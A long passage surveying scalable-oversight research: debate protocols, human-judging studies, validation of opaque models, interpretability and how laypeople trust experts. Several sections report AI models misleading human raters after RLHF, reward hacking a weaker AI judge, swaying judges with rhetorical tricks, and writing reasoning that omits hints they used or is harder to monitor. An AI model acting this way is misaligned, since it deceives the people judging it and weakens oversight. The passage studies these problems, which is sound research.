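In 2020 Beth Barnes described a way for a dishonest debater to win, which had come up in debate experiments. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is really the product of two huge primes. Her opponent, Bob, can learn from a fast test that the number has factors, but not what they are. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. One of these claims must be false, but Bob can't tell which, because no publicly known method would find the factors in a reasonable time. He has to guess, and if he picks the wrong range he loses, even though he was right that the number isn't prime. In this example the judge could run the fast test too, but most arguments in ordinary language have no such test.

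*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) requires that the honest side can win with limited computation, even against an opponent whose computing power is unlimited. The protocol achieves this for some problems, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large piece of software, they would have to document how and why every part of the code works.

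Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed Bob's task from finding the flaw to estimating the probability that each of Alice's subclaims is true. Alice then has to pick an estimate she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and Alice's reward is proportional to Bob's error.

In the factoring example, Bob can say that each of the ten ranges has a 10% chance of containing the factor. Alice doesn't know where it is either. If she picks a range, it will probably be empty, and Bob's estimate will be off by only ten percentage points. If she splits that range into ten and picks again, he will be off by one point, and after another round by a tenth of a point. Alice therefore gains very little by hiding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, with computing power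 not too far above Alice's, can on average withstand any false argument.

A drawback is that some sound arguments also fail. Alice can count on winning with a true claim only if she knows the answers to her own subclaims and her argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × ε of changing. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, and Alice claims that most did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, a one-in-ten chance of error in each can be enough to overturn it, so ρ is 10.

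Alice's guaranteed reward shrinks by a factor of ρ at each level of the argument. If she splits a million-step proof into ten parts, then splits each part into ten, and so on, she reaches single steps after six levels, and the guarantee falls to a ten-millionth of a point. So the method suits conclusions that draw on many overlapping pieces of evidence, and does badly with long arguments in which every step has to be correct. Mathematical proofs are such arguments, but proof checkers already handle those.

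An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three mathematicians who then joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026. The computing Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level, so Alice has to be limited to a few at a time.

### How well people judge debates

Early experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate in this setup helped both people and weaker AI models reach the right answer. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when AI judges had all the information the debaters had, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. More recent studies have recruited people who hold strong views or know little about the subject.

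In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptics. Each person first answered alone, then questioned two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, and both groups gained about seven points. In other sessions the same people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for a randomly assigned side, and accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Of the 140 sessions in which the person started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, just over half ended with the wrong answer.

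The largest of these studies is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), with 507 human judges. The questions came from ten little-known scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the judges began with a false belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser again made no real difference.

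That is a clear improvement, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% the judges would have got by guessing between the two answers. If people are equally good at recognising true and false claims, a verdict that is right 57.6% of the time has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, compared with about 2.3 for the COVID-19 study. Accuracy rose a little, to 65.3%, when small groups voted and more confident members' votes counted for more. Discussing the debate as a group did not improve accuracy.

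Most people would have answered more accurately if they had asked an AI model and believed it. Five commercial models that Carro and colleagues tested as judges answered 85% to 93% of the same questions correctly before seeing any debate. The single adviser did badly in both studies because it had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Debate is therefore useful mainly when people have reason to think a model may be arguing for something false. The questions also required specialist facts but little reasoning, so the results are weak evidence of how people would judge an argument too complex for them to follow.

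A skilled debater might also win through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people judge debates about short detective stories with a known culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy, or repeating early information so that it would stick. The evidence in the story stayed the same. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the right person. The study was too small to show which tricks worked.

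Two features of the study's design probably made the effect larger than it would be in a real debate. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had already swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the fallacy or explain the jargon, as an opponent is supposed to do. The study shows that such tricks can sway people, but not how well a good opponent could counter them.

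### When a model trains on the judge's approval

AI companies often train their models on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the company adjusts the main model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If raters sometimes approve of wrong answers, training can make those answers more common or more convincing.

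*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after RLHF. In one experiment, people had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage they could consult. They accepted 46.7% of the model's wrong answers before RLHF and 70.2% after it, although the model was hardly more accurate. Even if they had accepted every right answer, their approval would have had a likelihood ratio of only 2.1 before RLHF and 1.4 after it. In another experiment, students had ten minutes to test a computer program, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

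These results measure what people accepted, but the training that produced the answers was unusual. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training software cut the passages so short that, in about 86–88% of cases, the model could not have worked out the right answer. The model that predicted the ratings never saw the passages, so it could reward answers for sounding right but could not check them. When they fixed these problems in one of the experiments and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

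They did not repeat the part with human judges, and they don't dispute that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues' results show that people accept more wrong answers after a model has trained on ratings that ignore the evidence, but those results are weak evidence about the size of the effect in a well-designed system.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, found a similar problem with an AI judge and tested debate as a remedy. The researchers trained a model to solve mathematics problems using only a weaker model's verdicts as feedback. Without debate, the judge soon gave higher and higher scores while the share of correct answers fell. With debate, the model also learned to criticise solutions, and the judge read the criticism before deciding. The judge's verdicts then stayed reliable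 for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

The critics also needed a length limit. In early trials, they wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time because length swayed the judge. A limit of 150 words solved this, but may have kept the critics from explaining subtle errors.

### Claims with parts a judge can check

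A critic helps most when it gives the judge something to check. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker AI models judged stronger models' solutions to programming and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

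The gain came mainly from rejecting wrong solutions. A critic who thinks a program is faulty can name an input on which it fails, and the judge can run the program on that input. There is no equally simple way to show that a program works, because nobody can try every input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example in which two debaters argue over a large software change. The dispute narrows to one function, then to a library it uses, and finally to which version of that library is installed. The judge can look up the version, even though they could never have reviewed the whole change.

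Many claims have some parts like this and others that no amount of questioning will settle:

| Claim | What a judge can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| This table is the product of those two | Random tests of the whole table | Less than one chance in a million of error |
| This program never crashes | Any input that a critic says will crash it | Inputs nobody has tried, unless there is a formal proof |
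| This document supports the conclusion | Quotations and page references | How to weigh passages that point in different directions |
| This drug helps most patients | Trial records and the calculations based on them | Whether patients outside the trial are similar |
| This reform will raise wages within ten years | The data and arithmetic behind the forecast | The result, for ten years |
| This way of sharing the costs is fair | How much each group would pay | Which standard of fairness to use |

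Checking the steps of an argument supports its conclusion only if the conclusion follows from them, and a judge may be unable to tell whether it does. An AI system that chooses which of its own steps to show can also leave out the faulty one, so an opponent must choose what the judge checks, as in a debate, or the choice must be random, as in Freivalds's test.

Some claims can't be broken down, such as the predictions that Google's neural network makes from photographs of the retina. Two debaters could invent explanations for a prediction, but a judge would have no way of knowing whether either described what the network had done. The judge could, however, compare many of the network's predictions with the patients' records.

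## Judging predictions whose reasons cannot be stated

Many AI findings are patterns across very many variables, without a formal proof that software could check or an argument that critics could challenge. The main way to check such a finding is to compare its predictions with what happens. The conclusions this comparison supports depend on how carefully people carry it out and on whether later cases resemble the ones they tested.

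### Why a pattern may have no short summary

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 yes-or-no facts about each patient, and half of its patients have a certain disease. Each fact points to the right answer 51% of the time, independently of the others. A doctor who relies on one fact does hardly better than a coin toss, but a program that follows the majority of all 10,000 does very well. In a patient with the disease, about 5,100 facts point to it, give or take 50, and the program is wrong only if the number falls below 5,000.

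| Facts used | Patients judged correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 100 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

An explanation that lists a hundred reasons therefore leaves out nearly everything that makes the program accurate. The method can be summarized as "go with the majority", but applying it requires knowing, for each fact, whether "yes" or "no" points to the disease. If those directions follow no pattern, writing them down takes at least 10,000 entries. In a neural network, what one fact indicates can also depend on other facts, and 10,000 facts form about 50 million pairs.

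A short summary exists if the signals share a cause. For example, thousands of pixels in an x-ray may be slightly darker because a bone is thin, and a doctor can then summarize them all as "thin bone". Researchers can look for such causes, but failing to find one doesn't prove there is none.

### What networks detect in x-rays

Radiologists generally can't tell a patient's race from an x-ray, and most had assumed that race made no difference to reading one. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random patient from a group than to a random patient outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On x-rays, the networks reached 0.91 to 0.99, even with images from hospitals that had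 supplied no training data.

Gichoya and colleagues then tested possible explanations. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. The networks still did well on images with the brightest parts, such as bone, removed, and on images filtered until no anatomy was visible. In most cases they did nearly as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole. The researchers could not identify any feature that accounted for the result.

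In 2024 William Lotter showed that the networks' predictions of race depend partly on how technicians take and process the x-rays, which differed somewhat between racial groups in the data. The same year Yuzhe Yang and colleagues found that networks trained to detect disease can use demographic information as a shortcut. Removing the shortcut made the networks fairer at the hospitals that had supplied the training data, but the improvement often disappeared elsewhere. The high scores for predicting race had shown that the images contained information about race, but not how much of it came from patients' bodies and how much from the equipment.

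### How to test a model by its results

A model with enough adjustable numbers can memorise its training cases, so researchers test it on held-out data, which are cases it did not train on. Gichoya and colleagues distinguish internal validation, on unseen cases from the same dataset as the training cases, from external validation, on a completely different dataset. Performance can be much lower in external validation. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia using x-rays from two hospital systems. About a third of the patients in one system had pneumonia, compared with about one in a hundred in the other. The network could identify almost perfectly which system an image came from, and this alone would rank most patients correctly. Its AUC was 0.93 on unseen images from those two systems and 0.82 on images from a third system.

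Held-out data can also leak. When a language model has trained on much of the internet, its training data may include the outcome of any past event. Researchers who try many models on the same cases and report the best one are also partly reporting luck. If 1,024 models each guess ten coin tosses, on average one gets all ten right. Registering predictions before the outcome exists deals with both problems, provided that people register every prediction, not just the ones they later like.

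When predictions are probabilities, a scoring rule measures how good they are. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Suppose it rains on eight out of ten such days. The average is then (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.16. Saying 100% each day would have given 0.20, and saying 50% would have given 0.25. Forecasters therefore do best on average by stating the probability they actually believe.

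A Brier score means little without a baseline. In a desert where it rains one day in a hundred, someone who always predicts a 1% chance of rain gets a Brier score of about 0.01 without any skill.

Even accurate predictions may not help anyone who acts on them. A randomised trial can test whether they do, because chance decides which patients get care with the AI system, so any difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from using it. The Swedish MASAI trial assigned about 106,000 women either to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which an AI risk score determined whether one or two would read it. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the system and 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the number of cancers found between screenings also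 matters. Results published in 2026 showed 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with the system and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be chance. The trial provided good evidence that the system did not make screening worse, without anyone having to state the rule behind its scores.

### The forecasting contests of 2026

Forecasting contests test AI systems publicly in a similar way. In early 2026 Metaculus, a forecasting website, asked bots and ten professional forecasters for probabilities of future events, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. The organisers hid the professionals' forecasts so the bots could not copy them. On the 99 questions that both groups answered, a team of the ten best bots scored −1.25 against the professionals, where 0 means equal accuracy. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots had scored −20.03. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*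 (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the latest round.

Neither 2026 gap between the professionals and the bots is statistically significant, but this does not show that the two sides are equal. The spring result was compatible with anything from the professionals leading by nearly five points to the bots leading by over two. Individual professionals also did better than the team scores suggest, as four of the ten beat every bot in the summer round.

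In another contest last summer, the Metaculus Cup, bots held five of the top ten places on 20 August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes one of the bots. AI systems finished first and second in September. *ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 on this benchmark and the superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better). By July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, had concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably closed.

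Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market price, which is already a good forecast. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared forecasters with someone who just repeats that price. Of those who had answered enough market questions by 11 August, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably did better after Dominus adjusted for the number of forecasters tested. This applies to the superforecasters too, so it does not refute the claim of parity, but parity on these questions may mean that both sides add little to the market price.

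The contests provide much more evidence about the forecasts than about the reasons given for them. On yes-or-no questions, Metaculus used the median of its ten bots' forecasts as the team's forecast. Each bot may have written a rationale for its own number, but none of these is the reason for the team's forecast.

### How much a clean record supports

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of cases, independently each time. Its chance of getting through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take the largest plausible failure rate after n cases without a failure to be the p at which this chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This rule of thumb, called the "rule of three", also left a neural network's verdicts on the four-colour theorem in doubt.

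After 3,000 trials without a failure, people can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a system that handles a million cases a year would fail in a thousand of them. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. One failure among the 3,000 raises the limit to about 1 in 630. The trials must also be independent. Ten scans each from 300 patients provide less evidence than 3,000 independent trials, because whatever causes an error on one scan of a patient will probably cause an error on the next.

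The rule is especially restrictive for rare disasters. NASA's space shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before *Challenger* broke up in January 1986. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a failure rate as high as 1 in 8. Richard Feynman, who served on the official inquiry, found that managers had put the risk at 1 in 100,000. Two of the programme's 135 flights ended in disaster.

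Civil engineers can defend very low failure rates without building three million test bridges because they understand the mechanics well enough to calculate what a bridge will bear. People have no such argument for an opaque model and must rely on its track record, which provides the least evidence about the rarest failures.

### When the record stops being a guide

A track record is evidence only about the kinds of cases it contains. The program KataGo played the board game Go at a superhuman level, but Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program that won more than 97% of its games against it. It won mainly by slowly encircling groups of stones that KataGo treated as safe. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program. Millions of ordinary games had not revealed the flaw because ordinary opponents don't play that way.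 Unfamiliar cases can also arise without an opponent, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a new disease appears.

A track record comes too late to help people judge forecasts of distant outcomes. The questions in the Metaculus spring contest had answers by May, so the bots' scores are evidence about forecasts a few months ahead. Testing a ten-year forecast directly takes ten years, and by then nobody will be using the model that made it. People can check the forecast's intermediate steps earlier, but a model that predicts next year's wages correctly may still be wrong about the long-term effect of a reform.

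A one-off decision provides even less evidence about which system forecasts better. Suppose one system gives a merger a 90% chance of success and another gives it 60%. If the merger succeeds, the result favours the first system by a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. The systems' forecasts of other mergers may help, but somebody has to decide which mergers are similar enough, and an opaque model gives little guidance on that.

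People may also act on a prediction in ways that change the outcome. Say a model identifies 100 patients who each have a 40% risk of a dangerous infection, and doctors give them a treatment that halves the risk. About 20 fall ill instead of 40. The model appears to have overestimated the risk, and a new model trained on these records would rate such patients as needing less attention. The reverse can happen when police send more patrols to places where a program predicts crime. They record more crime there, which seems to confirm the prediction.

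In a well-known medical example, a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the hospital records because hospitals had been sending asthmatics straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. If doctors had used the prediction to send asthmatics home, they would have removed the treatment that made the prediction accurate.

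### London and Rudin on opaque medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should value tested accuracy above explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium's effect on mood is still not fully understood. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials disproved this. London called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". He concluded that when people know little about the causes of a disease, choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand can lead to deaths.

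London wanted regulators to restrict each such model to the specific tasks for which studies had established its accuracy, as they do when they approve a drug for particular uses. In his view, the pneumonia network correctly predicted who was likely to die under normal care, and the mistake would have been to use it for the different question of who needed care.

The same year, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable one, which people can follow directly, does equally well. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a program with secret workings that courts have used to predict reoffending. Using data from Florida, Rudin and colleagues found a rule that was about as accurate. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for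 anybody with more than three. A defendant can check whether the court has the right age and number of offences, and can argue that the rule is unfair.

Rudin also objects to keeping the opaque model and explaining it afterwards. Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues say in a paper, summarised in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, that such an explanation is usually a simpler model that approximates the opaque one, which still makes the decisions. A simpler model that always agreed with the opaque one could replace it. If it agrees 90% of the time, it gives the wrong account of one decision in ten, and a patient cannot tell which.

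London and Rudin disagree less about principle than about how often accuracy and clarity conflict. Rudin's rule does not require giving up accuracy, and London has no reason to prefer an opaque model that does no better than a clear one. For tables of meaningful facts, such as age and number of offences, Rudin is often right that the conflict is small. By 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues had built a readable model for pneumonia that did about as well as standard opaque methods. Images are harder because a single pixel means nothing. Rudin's group has built image networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples, but a doctor still has to work out what makes two parts similar.

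London's argument is strong if an opaque model is clearly more accurate, because a loss of two percentage points in accuracy means 200 more mistakes in every 10,000 patients. But in the pneumonia case, the network's predictions about asthmatics matched the records, so testing it on similar records would not have exposed the danger. A trial might have exposed it, but only after some asthmatics had gone without intensive care. Doctors who read the clear model could see the odd rule about asthma before anybody was harmed.

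*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews this debate and finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation. That conclusion seems right for a system like the one in the Swedish trial, where a radiologist still read every scan.

### Using opaque models to discover and to justify

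Whether opacity matters also depends on what people do with a model's output. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), Duede argues that opacity does no harm when the output only guides scientists towards a promising hypothesis, because they will test the hypothesis by other means. It becomes a problem when scientists treat the output itself as a finding, since they then need to evaluate the reasons for it.

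A project in knot theory shows how such predictions can be used harmlessly. In 2021, researchers at DeepMind trained a network to predict one property of a knot from a list of geometric measurements. The network did far better than chance, and the researchers worked out which measurements its predictions depended on most. Two mathematicians, András Juhász and Marc Lackenby, used this to guess a formula relating the property to those measurements. They found counterexamples to their first guess, corrected it, and proved the new version. The proof does not depend on the network, so distrust of neural networks is no reason to doubt the theorem.

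Google's retina network could be used in either way. If its success leads eye doctors to look for differences between men's and women's retinas, and they find some, nothing more is needed from the network. If a clinic enters the network's answer in a patient's file, the answer itself needs support. Duede's distinction doesn't settle how much support is enough, or what kind. London would accept a record of accurate answers for similar patients, at least as grounds for acting on the answer. That seems reasonable for treating a patient, but a scientist who wants to know how the retinas differ would learn very little from it.

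### Teaching a program's concepts to grandmasters

People may be able to learn what a model has learned even if nobody can put it into words. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess far better than any human. They looked for concepts in its network as follows:

1. Take a position and compare the line of play that AlphaZero prefers with worse lines that it considered.
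2. Find a direction in the network's internal numbers that separates the preferred line from the others, using as few of the numbers as possible. This direction is the candidate concept.
3. Keep the concept only if another AI system improves after studying positions that illustrate it, and if it contains information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.
4. Choose positions that illustrate the concept and give them to people as puzzles.

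In one of the positions, most players would keep attacking the black king by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back and slowly moves its pieces to the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep its advantage.

Four top grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved puzzles without help. They then studied similar puzzles together with AlphaZero's moves, and finally solved new ones. The table gives the share of puzzles in which they found AlphaZero's moves:

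| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but each percentage seems to rest on only 12 or 16 puzzles, in which case the fourth player's gain was a single puzzle. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the gain may have come from practice, or from realising that the answers were often surprising. The published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), is suitably careful and says that the results "suggest an improvement".

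The grandmasters learned from examples, not from a stated rule. Schut and colleagues write that the concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them, and describe the one behind the queen move only roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. The players gained real understanding, since they could apply what they learned to new positions. But this depended on the pupils being some of the world's best players, and on AlphaZero being able to supply any number of examples with reliable answers. Neither condition would hold for someone trying to learn why a model predicts that a reform will fail.

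Other chess research suggests that some of a network's knowledge may be very different from human concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) looked for human ideas, such as control of the centre, in a network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect these ideas with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones, which contribute more to the network's strength. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or may represent familiar ones in a form the method could not detect.

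### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how a model reached its output, and plausible if it makes sense to people. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how an earlier Claude model added 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the correct answer, 95, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. This explanation was plausible but not faithful, because the network had not added the numbers that way.

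Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by changing what it identifies as important and checking whether the output changes as it should. Gichoya and colleagues did this with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly most affect a network's output. When they covered the highlighted parts, the networks' AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. The highlighted parts were therefore relevant, but the images contained much other relevant information that the maps did not highlight.

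In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by replacing a network's learned numbers with random ones, which destroyed everything it had learned. Some popular methods still produced nearly the same maps. Those maps mostly traced the outlines of objects in the picture, so they looked convincing whether or not the network worked.

Researchers can also give a model a reason to choose an answer and check whether its explanation mentions that reason. In another experiment from 2025, a team at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned this only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may leave even more of their reasoning unwritten. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out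 its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor.

This gives researchers a reason to look at the network's internal numbers directly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for turning them into text. An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it from the compressed version. Here, the compressed version is a passage of ordinary language. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the passage must carry much of the same information. It could still contain false or invented details that make little difference to the rebuilding, so each statement needs its own test.

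Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present another tool, which reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its processing. They judge it by whether it finds the intermediate steps that the model actually uses. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas might first identify Texas and then Austin, or it might have memorised the whole answer. Researchers at Anthropic showed that one model used the intermediate step by replacing its internal representation of Texas with that of California, after which it answered Sacramento. A merely plausible explanation of the model would not have allowed them to predict this change.

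Tests like this work for single steps, but the leading teams no longer expect to explain whole models soon. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. A year later, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that can improve safety within 18 months. Anthropic now helps monitor its models with tools that translate their internal activity into text, but it does not consider these tools reliable enough to be its main defence.

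Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, is more optimistic. In October 2026 he argued that much of the apparent disorder inside neural networks comes from researchers misreading them. He re-examined a neuron in an old image network that had seemed to mix cars and cats, and found that it responded to a V shape common to both. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (2026) also reports criticism from Chris Potts of Stanford University, who called the argument little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

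Even if Cammarata is right about individual neurons, a model's predictions may not be much easier to explain. In the hospital with 10,000 weak signals, the doctors knew exactly what every signal meant. But they couldn't briefly explain why the program predicted that a particular patient was ill, because its accuracy came from adding up thousands of facts that were almost useless on their own.

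## How non-experts decide which experts to trust

Few patients can test a hospital's prediction program against its records, and few people have a computer with enough memory to recheck the Riemann proof. Everyone else relies on someone who has checked, or claims to have, and must judge whether that person deserves trust. This is hardest when experts disagree or cannot follow the claim themselves.

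### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered a novice who hears one expert assert a claim and another deny it. The novice doesn't know enough to judge the claim directly and has no time to learn. Hardwig had called a layperson's trust in experts blind. Goldman thought it need not be, because a novice can have grounds for thinking that one expert has better reasons than the other without knowing what those reasons are. He listed five kinds of evidence:

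1. the experts' arguments, including how they deal with each other's objections
2. the agreement of other experts
3. credentials, and ratings by people who assess experts
4. interests and biases
5. track records

Goldman assumed that genuine experts know their subject. Some of the evidence non-experts use to decide which experts to trust becomes much weaker when the experts rely on an AI system whose reasoning they cannot follow.

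Novices can rarely check the technical steps of an argument, but they can watch how a debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never replies, the first probably knows more. Goldman put less weight on speed and polish, which a witness can acquire through coaching. But with an AI finding, an expert can pass each objection to the model and read out its answer. The novice then learns mainly how persuasive the model's answers are, and they may be just as persuasive when the claim is false.

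Goldman treated credentials as a form of agreement, since a university gives degrees to people who have mastered the methods and facts that its own staff accept. A doctorate in number theory is good evidence that somebody can follow other number theorists' proofs, but weaker evidence that they would notice if a build of 175,187 Lean files had left one out. New doctorates may also be worse evidence than old ones. In *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Koberda (2026) points out that a strong thesis used to be a fairly reliable sign of its author's skill and persistence, but a student can now get an AI system to prove the theorems.

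Outsiders can learn about experts' interests without understanding the claim. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In the Riemann case, anyone can see that Anthropic gains if people believe its model found a proof. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to spot from outside, and experts who all depend on a few AI companies for their tools could develop such a bias.

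Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who has seen many such predictions come true can infer that astronomers have some way of knowing, and can extend some trust to the people they train. But a radiologist with twenty years of good diagnoses has a record in reading scans, and may be a poor judge of a program that detects patterns no radiologist can see. To decide whether to trust the program, the novice needs its own record, or that of radiologists working with it, as in the Swedish screening trial.

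### Fields with no test for outsiders

Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, was more hopeful than Goldman. She proposed that laypeople assess four things:

- expertise, on a scale that runs from people with no scientific training, through active researchers in the field, to its leaders
- honesty, where the warning signs include conflicts of interest, faked data and a habit of misrepresenting opponents
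- responsibility, which includes sharing data, submitting work to peer review before telling the press, and answering objections
- consensus, so that laypeople suspend judgement until trustworthy experts largely agree, and then accept their view despite a few dissenters

In one of Anderson's examples, someone who denies evolution says there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils that leads from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats the claim. An observer who knows nothing about fossils can still see that the denier has not answered. Anderson applied her criteria to global warming and concluded that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web could easily use them.

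Global warming was a favourable case because surveys of scientists and reports from national academies already existed, whereas a new AI finding has neither. Someone applying Anderson's criteria to the Riemann proof the day it was announced might also have been too suspicious of it. Alpöge announced it with a four-page note and no peer-reviewed paper, which would normally count against a researcher, but the code he released was better evidence than a positive referee's report.

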